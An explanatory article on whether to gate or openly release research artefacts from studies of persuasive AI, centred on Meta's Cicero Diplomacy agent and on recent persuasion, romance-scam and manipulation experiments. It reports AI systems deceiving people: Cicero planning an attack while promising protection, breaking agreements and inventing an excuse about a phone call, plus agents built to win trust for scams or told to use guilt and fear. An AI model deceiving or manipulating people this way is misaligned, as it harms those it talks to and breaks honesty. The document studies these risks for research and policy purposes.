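# Gated access and open release for AI systems that can persuade people

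## What can be released, and what a gate is

Research on AI persuasion examines whether software that converses in ordinary language can change what people believe or do. The software is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have built systems that shift opinions on public policy, win a stranger's trust over a week of messages, or get people to give money away. A persuasion-capable system is one that has done any of these things in tests with people.

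A team that builds a persuasive AI system usually has a paper, some code, the prompts it gave the model, perhaps a model of its own, and often thousands of conversations with a record of who changed their mind. For each of these, the team has to decide whether to post it for everyone, give it to people who ask, or keep it. The material is dual use, meaning it can serve protection and research but also harm. For example, the same transcripts could help people build a scam detector or a more effective AI scammer.

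Researchers may have to justify withholding material. USENIX expects authors to share datasets, scripts and code when they submit to its large computer-security conference in 2026. Authors who can't must explain why, and USENIX's rules for artefacts require reviewers to agree with the explanation. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* makes rejection the penalty for failing to share, even after a paper has been conditionally accepted.

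### How well these systems persuade

The decision matters mainly because these systems are persuasive. The most direct evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, posted in June 2026 and revised in November). They ran four preregistered experiments, filing each design publicly before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

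The AI faced progressively stronger human opponents. It led 132 ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 percentage points and 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 5.6. It beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6, even though they had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research each. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they still trailed by 4.1.

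When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the volume of information, whether or not it is true, since the count of all claims predicted persuasion better than the count of accurate ones.

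The third experiment tested 19 professional canvassers, who trailed the AI by 5.9 points. The fourth measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

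These effects faded. Among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The participants were also paid survey-takers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and a pound is a small amount to give. Still, the immediate advantage over experts is solid, and the team achieved it by giving general-purpose commercial models a written prompt, without training them to persuade.

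Fraud depends less on facts than policy arguments do, and more on trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals build an intimate relationship by text before steering the victim into a fake investment. They had 22 volunteers message two partners for a week, one a person and the other an AI agent that mimicked human texting. The volunteers trusted the agent more, and they complied with its request to install a harmless app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partners. The sample is small and mostly from a university, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the direction of the difference.

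### The artefacts

An artefact is anything a research project produces that others could reuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and places the system prompt in a separate layer with the product people use. Persuasion research needs a finer division, because a category such as "code" or "data" can include both harmless and hazardous artefacts.

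The paper alone gives readers a fair amount they can use. Someone who learns that packing a conversation with facts works better than telling stories can apply that with any chatbot. Releasing the prompts saves them the work of turning the finding into instructions. Teams disagree about how much that matters. Hackenburg and colleagues print their system prompts word for word in an appendix, while Gressel and colleagues withhold theirs, arguing that code and prompts "materially enable deceptive social engineering".

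Code comes in at least two kinds. Analysis code recomputes the statistics in the paper, so people can use it to check the result but not to persuade anyone. Agent code runs the persuader by passing messages between the model and a chat service, timing the replies and keeping the persona consistent. Someone with agent code and access to a suitable model has most or all of a working system.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model privately and alter it, for instance through post-training, which is further training that changes how the model behaves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that after an open release, users tend to fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards, merge it with others and upload the results, and that the developer's safety evaluation of the original does not cover these modified versions.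 In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, meaning what is available, from access, meaning who has the money, skill and equipment to use it. A small model can run on a personal computer, but they estimate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least eight top-end graphics chips, at a total cost of $200,000 or more before servers.

Training conversations show how people respond when a system tries to persuade them. They can teach a model to imitate the exchanges, and they may expose the people who took part. Records of who changed their mind are a separate artefact, though teams usually store them with the conversations. Together, the two can be used to train a model to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations with such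 records to train a reward model, which scores candidate replies by their predicted effect on a person's views. Using the reward model raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9.

Test sets for detectors are collections of example messages for checking whether a filter catches manipulation. For the romance-scam study, the team generated 250 week-long dialogues with GPT-4.1 and tested three commercial moderation tools on them. None of the tools correctly identified any of the dialogues. A filter's developer can use the same dialogues to measure improvement. A scammer could in principle use them to find out what filters miss, although the paper already discloses this for the three tools tested.

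### Open release, request-based release and withholding

Open release means posting an artefact where anyone can download it without approval. Request-based release means giving it only to approved applicants. Withholding means not releasing it and giving outsiders no way to apply. A gate is the step where someone decides who receives the artefact.

These terms fit onto an older, more detailed scale. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) ranked the ways developers released AI systems between 2018 and 2022, from fully closed to fully open.

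| Level | What outsiders get | Example from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Simple use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
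| Downloadable | The model's files, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | BigScience's BLOOM |

Withholding is at the closed end of Solaiman's scale. Open release covers the fully open end and any download available to everyone. Request-based release has no level of its own, because Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice from the technical form of release. A developer can offer a hosted model, an API or a download to everyone or only to approved users.

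Whether a model is hosted or downloaded largely determines how much control the gate gives. The operator of a hosted model can watch what approved users do and cut them off, but can do neither once they have downloaded the model. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable systems, since approved users can share their credentials or send the file to a colleague, but still counts it as a barrier. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

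A persuasion study mostly produces files, such as transcripts, spreadsheets of ratings, scripts and prompts. Its gates therefore usually restrict downloads, and gates of this kind leak more than others.

The scale ranks whole systems, but a research team can choose how to release each artefact separately. Gressel and colleagues post their synthetic dialogues, the code that generated them and the code that tested the filters. They withhold the interview transcripts and a scam playbook. It is unclear from the paper whether they will share the agent's source code. In their ethics statement, they offer it to verified researchers after ethical review, which is request-based release, but in their open-science appendix they list it among the things they will not distribute.

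### Common kinds of gate

The simplest gate is an application form. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and data, describes its version in *Gated datasets*. Applicants give a username and email address, and the dataset's author can add further fields, such as employer, country, intended use, or a box agreeing to non-commercial use. The site approves requests automatically by default, so an author who wants to judge applicants has to switch on manual approval. Under the definition above, a form on the default setting is barely a gate, because nobody decides who gets access. The author can later block a user, which stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies the user has already made.

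With a password gate, anyone may download the encrypted files, but only someone with the password can open them. A research proposal is more demanding, because applicants must explain their work and why it needs the artefact. Meta used both for Cicero, its agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) announces open code and invites proposals for the data. The project's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, tells users to request the password for the weights by email.

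Medical research offers stricter examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to dbGaP and UK Biobank, two biomedical data repositories that admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards after admission. It also recommends sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without receiving its weights. As with a hosted service, the operator of a sandbox keeps the only copy of the weights and can close a researcher's account.

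Licence terms often accompany these arrangements. They set out what a recipient may do but don't determine who gets access, so they aren't a gate, though people often mistake them for one. Some AI licences prohibit particular uses, but Solaiman notes that owners struggle to enforce them on downloadable models, whose use they can't fully monitor. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in military applications that their licence prohibited.

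### Three purposes of a gate

USENIX's 2026 call for papers gives examples of acceptable reasons for not sharing an artefact: licensing restrictions, keeping attack methods from attackers until defences are in place, and harm involving study subjects. These correspond closely to the purposes a gate on persuasion research can have: honouring a data supplier's licence, preventing misuse, and protecting the people in the data.

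A privacy gate exists because the people who typed the messages may not want strangers to read them. The useful measures are getting their consent, removing identifying details, and requiring recipients to store the data securely. When someone else owns the data and let the team use it on conditions, the release needs a licence gate. That gate lasts as long as the conditions do, whether or not the contents are dangerous.

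The value of a misuse gate depends on what an applicant would do with the artefact and what they could do without it. A substitute is a public model, dataset or method that gives a user much the same ability. Where a good substitute exists, the marginal risk of release (the harm it adds beyond what people could already do) is small, and turning an applicant away achieves little. Substitutes make no difference to a privacy gate, because a leaked conversation harms the person in it just as much when other people's conversations are already online.

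A gate that works for one purpose may do nothing for another. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues publish the data and analysis code behind their results and 24 example transcripts. They withhold the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work. They do so because transcripts often contain personal data and, with persuasion outcomes attached, could be used to train persuasion models. These two risks need quite different remedies. Deleting every name and address would ease the privacy problem but barely reduce the training value, since a reward model is trained on the arguments and their outcomes. The training value would fall much more if the outcomes were deleted, but the personal details would remain.

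Synthetic data addresses the privacy risk of a release but not the risk of misuse. The 250 romance-scam dialogues contain no real victims, but the team told the model to reproduce tactics from a real scammer's playbook. The generating code is public, though the playbook is not. Any added risk of misuse is probably slight, but that is because scam compounds already train their workers from such playbooks, not because the dialogues are synthetic.

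A gate that guards against one risk may also fail against another. Checking that an applicant is a genuine researcher may keep out fraudsters, but it will admit an academic who happens to recognise a participant. A tick-box promising non-commercial use gives a data supplier grounds for complaint against anyone who breaks the promise, but it won't stop a fraudster, who will tick it anyway. Even an automatic form helps protect privacy somewhat, because it gives the author a list of email addresses to write to if a participant withdraws consent, though this won't reach anyone who signed up with a throwaway address.

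## Meta's Cicero: open code, weights behind a password, conversations by proposal

In November 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in ordinary English. Meta set different access terms for nearly every part of the project, and four years later we can see some of what other researchers did with those parts.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, which are marked regions of the map. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn begins with private one-to-one negotiation, in which promises are not binding, and then all players submit their orders simultaneously. Two evenly matched units block each other, so a player who wants to advance usually needs support from another player's unit.

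### How Cicero negotiates

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a dialogue model steered by a planning engine. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards. The team trained it first on text from the internet and then on 40,408 games, containing about 12.9 million messages, from webDiplomacy, an online Diplomacy site.

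A model trained only to imitate these messages would write like a typical player, whether or not the messages helped Cicero. So the team gave the model an extra input called an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. If the plan has Cicero entering Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model writes a message asking for that support.

To train the model this way, the team had to label every old message with an intent. The players' eventual moves were a poor guide because players lie and change their minds. So the team trained a second model on conversations that looked truthful, and used it to predict what the two players would have done if the conversation had stopped at each message. In a small test, these labels matched the messages' content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

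The planning engine supplies the intents during play. It starts by predicting what everyone else will do, on the assumption that each player chooses the behaviour that maximises

U = u − λD

Here u is the player's expected result. D (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the behaviour departs from what a model trained on human games would predict, given the conversation so far. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. With a large λ, the predicted player acts like an ordinary human, mistakes included, and with a small λ the player pursues the best result.

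Both terms are needed. Meta gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. In the training games, people wrote such messages only after a real agreement, so a program that just imitated them might leave Paris even if it had never agreed to. The u term counts against that mistake.

The engine then chooses Cicero's own move and, from the moves the recipient is likely to make, the one that is best for Cicero. The dialogue model writes a message to fit both moves, which is how Cicero tries to persuade the recipient. Further filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by warning a neighbour of an attack.

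The estimates of u came from reinforcement learning, in which copies of the program played each other and learned from the results. These practice games had no dialogue, which affects what people can do with the released files.

### Results against people

The team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average is about 14%. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

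webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research, but nobody told the opponents that they were facing an AI in these particular games. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also expected disclosure to spoil the comparison, because in earlier experiments without dialogue some players had tried to find the AI in order to attack it. After the study they informed all the participants and asked for permission to publish the conversations. One player had voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in chat after a game, and nobody had done so during play.

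The scores don't measure how much Cicero's messages helped it win. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games in which the human players knew that an AI was taking part. The researchers asked players to enter their planned moves before negotiating, to detect when a suggestion changed someone's plan. Cicero won 20 of the games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other.

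The same researchers ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could communicate. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero did change people's moves, so it can persuade, but it seems to win mainly by planning well. Anyone who obtained the weights got a system that was very strong at strategy but fairly weak at persuasion.

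### The terms of release

Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* carries a copy of the project's README, where Meta sets out most of the terms.

| Artefact | Licence or condition | How outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the paper's figures and tables | Public deposit | Open download |
| Code | MIT licence, apart from one folder | Open download |
| Weights | Non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Encrypted download, with the password on request by email |
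| Logs of Cicero's games | Only conversations with players who consented | Open download |
| Human conversations used for training | Licensed from webDiplomacy | Accepted research proposal |

The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. One folder, which includes the tool that connects an agent to webDiplomacy for online play, is instead under a version of the AGPL, another open-source licence. Meta therefore published the agent code as well as the analysis, and anyone who obtained the weights would have had everything needed to run Cicero in online games against people. Meta last updated the repository in April 2023 and has since archived it. By December 2024 GitHub users had copied it to their own accounts 161 times, so Meta could hardly have withdrawn the code by then.

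The README lists no criteria for who can get the password to the weights and no questions for applicants to answer. If Meta sent the password to everyone who asked, requiring a request barely restricted access.

Meta's public descriptions of the weights are inconsistent. In its news announcement, Meta says it is open-sourcing "the code and models". Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* invites visitors to download the model and calls the work "open to the world". Meta AI's page about Cicero's games correctly tells readers to request access to the model. "Open source" is also a questionable label for the weights, because open-source licences normally permit commercial use.

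The game logs have the clearest basis for release because each conversation has only one human participant, and the team had asked that person for permission. Meta could hardly have predicted that the survey *AI Deception* (2023) would use Cicero's messages in the logs to dispute the team's description of the system as largely honest.

### The call for proposals

Researchers who wanted the training conversations had to enter a formal competition. Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022) opened on 15 November 2022, a week before Cicero's launch, and closed on 24 February 2023, with decisions due around 10 March. Successful applicants would get over 40,000 games and nearly 13 million messages.

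Only accredited academic institutions and legally recognised non-governmental organisations could apply, which left out companies and independent researchers. Meta also excluded government officials, political figures, politically affiliated businesses, and anyone who lived in a country under comprehensive US sanctions or was affiliated with an academic institution there. Each proposal needed a summary of one or two pages, a timeline with results expected within a year, a CV for every participant, and the organisation's tax and contact details. The suggested topics ranged from negotiation to AI safety.

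Access to the conversations was fully gated, because Meta's staff chose among named applicants whose institutions would be accountable for them. But the documents Meta required were mostly about the quality of the research. In the call, Meta did not ask for a plan to store the messages securely or to stop others from misusing them. It said recipients would get further terms after selection, which may have covered both.

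The route was also temporary, open for just over three months, and the call has no provision for later applicants. From March 2023, Meta was in effect withholding the conversations from newcomers, even though its launch post still includes an instruction for interested researchers to submit a proposal.

### The reasons Meta gave

In the paper's supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues say they restrict access to the conversations because players may have revealed personal information or had personal exchanges that they would not want strangers to read. Before handing over the data, webDiplomacy removed account identities and ran software to redact identifying details. The software caught every such detail in 100 games that people had also redacted by hand, but those games are only about a quarter of one percent of the collection, and a conversation can be private without containing a name or an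 address. The team relied on redaction and restricted access to protect these messages. It mentions asking the people who played against Cicero, but not the players who wrote these messages.

Ownership is a second possible reason. Bakhtin and colleagues state in their data availability note that Meta licensed the training data from webDiplomacy. They don't list the license's conditions there, so it is hard to know whether Meta was free to post the messages.

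Meta's researchers discuss manipulation and fraud under a separate heading. They write that the ability to steer a conversation towards a goal could help to teach someone a skill or to cheat someone out of money. They call for more research on detecting machine-written text and on requiring bots to identify themselves, before anyone deploys such technology in the real world. They do not cite fraud as a reason for restricting the conversations or connect it to the password on the weights. The documented reason for the strictest restriction, the one on the conversations, is the privacy of the Diplomacy players. Cicero is therefore not a precedent for gating a persuasive system because of what it might do to its targets.

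The privacy argument for restricting the messages also applies to the model weights. Bakhtin and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract passages of training data from a language model. Cicero's dialogue model was trained on the same 12.9 million messages, and anyone with the weights can query it privately without limit. Redaction reduces the harm, since names and contact details should already be missing from any extracted text. Even so, Meta required a CV and an accredited institution for access to the messages, but only an email for access to a model trained on them.

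The supplement and the call are in some tension. In the supplement, the team writes that only the authors had access to the messages, solely for this research, and that the data "will not be released publicly". The journal accepted the paper on 9 November 2022, and Meta opened the call six days later. The two can be reconciled, because giving data to selected universities isn't public release, and the limit to the authors may describe only the period of the research. But a webDiplomacy player who read the supplement would reasonably have concluded that no other team would see the messages. Meta doesn't explain the difference in the call.

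### What each gate decided

A reader with only the code can study the planning algorithm and reuse it elsewhere, but can't run Cicero. The repository includes scripts for training the dialogue models, but Meta warns in the README that these are "likely to be of limited use" without the human games, and that it provides them mostly as documentation. To train the models, the reader would have to find another large collection of negotiations.

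The password made a much bigger difference. Anyone who has it can run Cicero, play it against other agents or modify it. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the README confirms that they can also repeat the reinforcement learning without any human data. They don't need the data because the practice games contain no dialogue and the released models already contain what the team learned from human play. Meta's example commands assume 256 GPUs, but a single machine with eight can do the job, perhaps very slowly.

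That retraining changes how Cicero values positions and chooses moves, but it doesn't teach the dialogue model to write more convincing messages. Teaching it to do so requires conversations. Developers needed the password to get a working negotiator, and an accepted response to the call for proposals to build a different one with Meta's conversations.

Neither gate did much to prevent fraud, because Cicero was poorly suited to it. Its messages depend on intents, which consist of Diplomacy orders and mean nothing outside the game. A fraudster would have to replace the planner, define new intents and find new training conversations, which would leave little of Cicero. General-purpose chat models soon offered an easier starting point. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they play the full negotiating game without special training, so a developer no longer needs 40,000 games to get a program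 that negotiates. Their opponents were other models, however, so the result doesn't show that they persuade people as well as Cicero did.

Some people who could have got the weights from Meta lacked the hardware to run them. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) describe an adviser for human players that they built on Cicero. They report that it needs more than 35 gigabytes of memory on a high-end graphics chip, which puts it out of reach for many researchers and nearly all players.

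Other researchers did not have to request data from Meta because they needed only the moves. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested whether language models can predict the next position on a Diplomacy board. They used 33,279 no-negotiation webDiplomacy games from a 2019 collection.

### The limits of a shared password

Everyone who downloads Cicero's weights gets the same encrypted files, and the same password opens them. If a recipient passes the password on, Meta can't tell who leaked it because everyone's copy is identical. Meta's emails would show who asked for the password, but not who has it now.

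Meta can't take back the password either. If it encrypted the files again under a new password, the old one would fail on new downloads but still open copies people had kept. Anyone who had already decrypted the weights would no longer need a password.

The licence weakens the arrangement further. CC BY-NC 4.0 allows recipients to copy and share the material for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Unless Meta added conditions in its emails, a researcher who decrypted the weights and posted them for free would probably have complied with the licence.

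Meta could have controlled access somewhat better with little extra effort. If it had given each person a separate login or download link, it would have known whose credentials had been used and could have cancelled them before the next download. It could also have put a hidden mark in each recipient's copy of the weights to help trace a leak. Neither measure would have let Meta take back a file that someone had already downloaded. It could have kept that kind of control only by hosting Cicero instead of releasing the weights.

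A hosted version of Cicero that only played games would have prevented two research projects. Gu and colleagues rebuilt Cicero so that it showed its proposed moves and messages to a human player instead of sending them. Others extracted the part that estimates how good a position is and used it to detect lies.

The password did little more than make people contact Meta before using the model and give Meta a list of addresses. That is reasonable for a model with a low risk of misuse, but not a high one.

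### Who received the conversations

Meta doesn't seem to have published a list of successful applicants, so the evidence of who got access comes from researchers' papers. One group stands out, with members at the University of Maryland, Princeton, the University of Sydney and the University of Southern California. In their 2024 study of Cicero's persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues thank Meta for access to more than 40,000 games. Several of the same researchers then used the messages directly in *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which cites Meta's call as the source of its data.

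Their aim was to detect offers that are too good to be true. They convert a message into the moves it proposes and then use Cicero's value estimates to compute three quantities:

- **Bait** is what the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender kept the promise.
- **Switch** is what the recipient would lose if they accepted and the sender broke it.
- **Edge** is what the sender would gain if the recipient went along with the proposal while the sender followed a different plan.

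A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The team first tested it on messages that players had marked as true or false, from an older public collection of 12 games. Of the messages it flagged as lies, 95% were lies, but it found only 24% of all the lies. On the data from Meta, it flagged 1.4% of messages, and human checkers judged 73% of those to be deceptive. The best comparable figure for a language model without the value estimates was 28%.

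The detector misses most lies and works only on proposals with explicit moves, so it is far from a scam filter. It is still the kind of protective use that advocates of sharing hope for, and the team needed both gated artefacts to build and test it. Gu and colleagues, an overlapping group, thank Meta for open-sourcing Cicero and don't mention the conversations. They used the agent itself in 12 new games with 41 players. Novices accepted about a third of its suggested moves but only 6% of its suggested messages.

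Meta was one possible source of the conversations, and webDiplomacy was another. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) licensed 4,000 games, including their messages, from webDiplomacy's administrator, who selected games with experienced players. One of the four researchers, Daniel Fried, had also worked on Cicero.

Li and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each message, such as building rapport, reasoning or apologising, and compared them with how well the players did. They then trained three open models on 18,420 messages from phases in which players gained ground, which brought the models' mix of tactics closer to that of people. The researchers didn't test whether the models also negotiated more successfully, but training on conversations that worked is the basic way to build a more persuasive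 system. They could do this more than two years after Meta's deadline because webDiplomacy, the original supplier of the data, could still license it to whomever it chose.

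## The case for open publication

Under gated access, the person who decides who may examine the evidence usually belongs to the team whose claims an outsider would want to check. This is the strongest reason to publish openly, because critics can then download the evidence without that team's permission. Supporters of open publication add that defenders need examples of manipulation to build detectors, and that access on request favours people with the right employer or connections. Recent evidence also suggests that the danger from persuasive AI is smaller, at least in politics, than the best-known experiments imply.

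### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues said they had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, said it would "never intentionally backstab". Meta published the logs of Cicero's games, so outsiders could compare these descriptions with what Cicero wrote to people.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues went through the logs and reported numerous deceptions that the Cicero paper doesn't mention. In their main example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend them if anyone did so. Once England trusted the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the invasion before it made the promise, so it didn't break the promise because it later changed its mind. It also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and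 soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Two more of their examples came from Twitter. Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with the player controlling Russia. In another game, a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by writing that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

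These examples refute the claim of "never", but they don't show how often Cicero deceived people, because the researchers selected them and didn't count the promises Cicero kept. The researchers also inferred Cicero's plans from the order of its messages, not from the intents its planning engine set.

Wongkamjan and colleagues could estimate how often Cicero broke its promises because they ran it themselves. In their 24 games, people filled 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero filled the rest. The human players labelled the messages they sent as true or false, and marked the incoming ones they thought were lies. Separately, the researchers trained software to work out which moves a message promised, and compared those moves with the sender's final orders. By this measure, Cicero broke a promise in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet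 the players took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, and only 7.1% of other people's.

The software is crude. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it can't detect a general promise such as an offer of alliance. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did. If we count per seat instead of per message, the software flagged about 1.3 broken promises for Cicero and 1.4 for a human player. On this evidence, Cicero broke its word about as often as the people it played, so "largely honest" is a generous description and Park and colleagues' "an expert liar" is a harsh one.

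Park and colleagues needed only the game logs, which anyone could download, and some tweets for their published examples, but Wongkamjan and colleagues needed the code and the password for the weights. The logs wouldn't have been enough because their measure of persuasion depended on each player's plans before negotiation, and they got Cicero's plans by recording its intents as it played. They trained their message-reading software on an older collection, not on the conversations from Meta.

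Cicero is therefore a better argument for open logs than for open weights. *AI Deception* began as a critique of Meta's claim, and Park and colleagues ended by accusing Meta of getting a leading journal to publish a falsehood. Nobody knows whether Meta would have approved a proposal for that project, but because the logs were open, they didn't need its approval. Yet the password on the weights didn't stop Wongkamjan and colleagues from concluding that Cicero hadn't mastered the communication in Diplomacy. They thank one of Cicero's developers for his help and credit Meta's "commitment to open science" with making their work possible. Park and colleagues also want more oversight of research on deceptive AI, partly because the capabilities it develops could spread to open-source models.

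### Access without an introduction

DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories, produced two sets of conversations, which outsiders obtained in different ways. The first set came from the original experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. The team published the transcripts with the paper. The second set came from a website the team opened so that anyone could try the bot. The site drew more than 30,000 visitors in about four months.

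Justin Dollman got the website's data after meeting Costello, who had come to Stony Brook for a panel discussion. In *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), Dollman reports that 61% of the people he analysed became less certain of their theory and 17% became more certain. Costello was generous with the data, and there is no sign that he refused anyone. But a researcher who hadn't met him would have had to write to him without knowing whether he would share it.

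Anyone can read the published transcripts. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read them and drew on that reading in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Brown is an independent researcher, so he couldn't have applied to Meta for Cicero's training conversations.

The three researchers looked at how people resisted, which an average change in belief doesn't show. Some participants dismissed the bot as naive or gullible, as they might dismiss a person who trusts official sources too easily. Others became angry, and Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversation may have strengthened these participants' beliefs. The bot also relied heavily on techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses open questions and affirmation, though its prompt didn't mention these techniques. The prompt was one paragraph long, and the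 bot produced 1.4 million words from it. Because small changes in wording can change how a bot persuades, Wardle and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts and model versions in full.

Wardle and colleagues are more cautious about transcripts. People tell these bots about their health and politics, and the details can identify them even after their names are removed. The DebunkBot team redacted personal information, but Wardle and colleagues note that this isn't standard practice. Although they benefited from open transcripts themselves, one of their suggestions is tiered access to future ones, with stricter conditions for more sensitive material.

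### Open tests and open examples

Some teams publish their test but not the model that does the persuading. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two made-up health supplements. They then either discussed the choice with the model, which had a hidden goal, or read cards that mostly favoured one side. In one version of the discussion, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as inducing guilt, fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it the goal without these tactics and told it not to deceive.

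The model beat the cards on most measures for policy and investments, but its effects on supplement choices were weak and mixed. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained manipulative tactics when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Even so, the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A detector that counts such tactics may therefore miss effective persuasion while catching clumsy attempts.

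Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published their testing protocol, including the policies, the cards and the definitions of each tactic. The chat platform they used is also public, so other developers can run the same test on their own models. Outsiders can also see how Google got the manipulation results it reported when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The team had said only that it aimed to release the data.

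Other teams have released the persuasive texts themselves. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) had three models attack 972 press releases from ten US agencies and laboratories, mostly in defence. Each model applied 23 rhetorical techniques, such as straw men and appeals to fear, to each release and wrote every attack as both a press statement and a social media post. The team published the resulting 134,136 attacks. It described the structure of the prompt but withheld the text, which it judged to carry the most ethical risk if revealed.

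Kao and colleagues counted moral vocabulary in the attacks and found that GPT-4's leaned towards care and protection, while Llama 3.1's leaned slightly more towards loyalty. The prompt gave the models a persona and a writing style, which may have influenced this pattern. Because the prompt is withheld, outsiders can't test whether the pattern would hold with different wording. Withholding it may also add little safety, since anyone who wants to imitate the attacks has 134,136 finished examples.

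Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) released the code and all the prompts for *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, along with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts in six languages. They started from news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates that people had labelled as persuasive. Four models then paraphrased these texts, made them more forceful or subtler, or wrote new ones from a summary.

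The team next asked four models to pick out the persuasive texts, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In English, the scores were about 10% higher for freely written AI texts than for human writing, and about 20% lower for texts that AI had made subtler. On news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini's score dropped from 0.74 to 0.40. The researchers also found stylistic clues that a detector could use. For example, the AI texts repeated words less than human texts, and the subtle ones used "might" more often.

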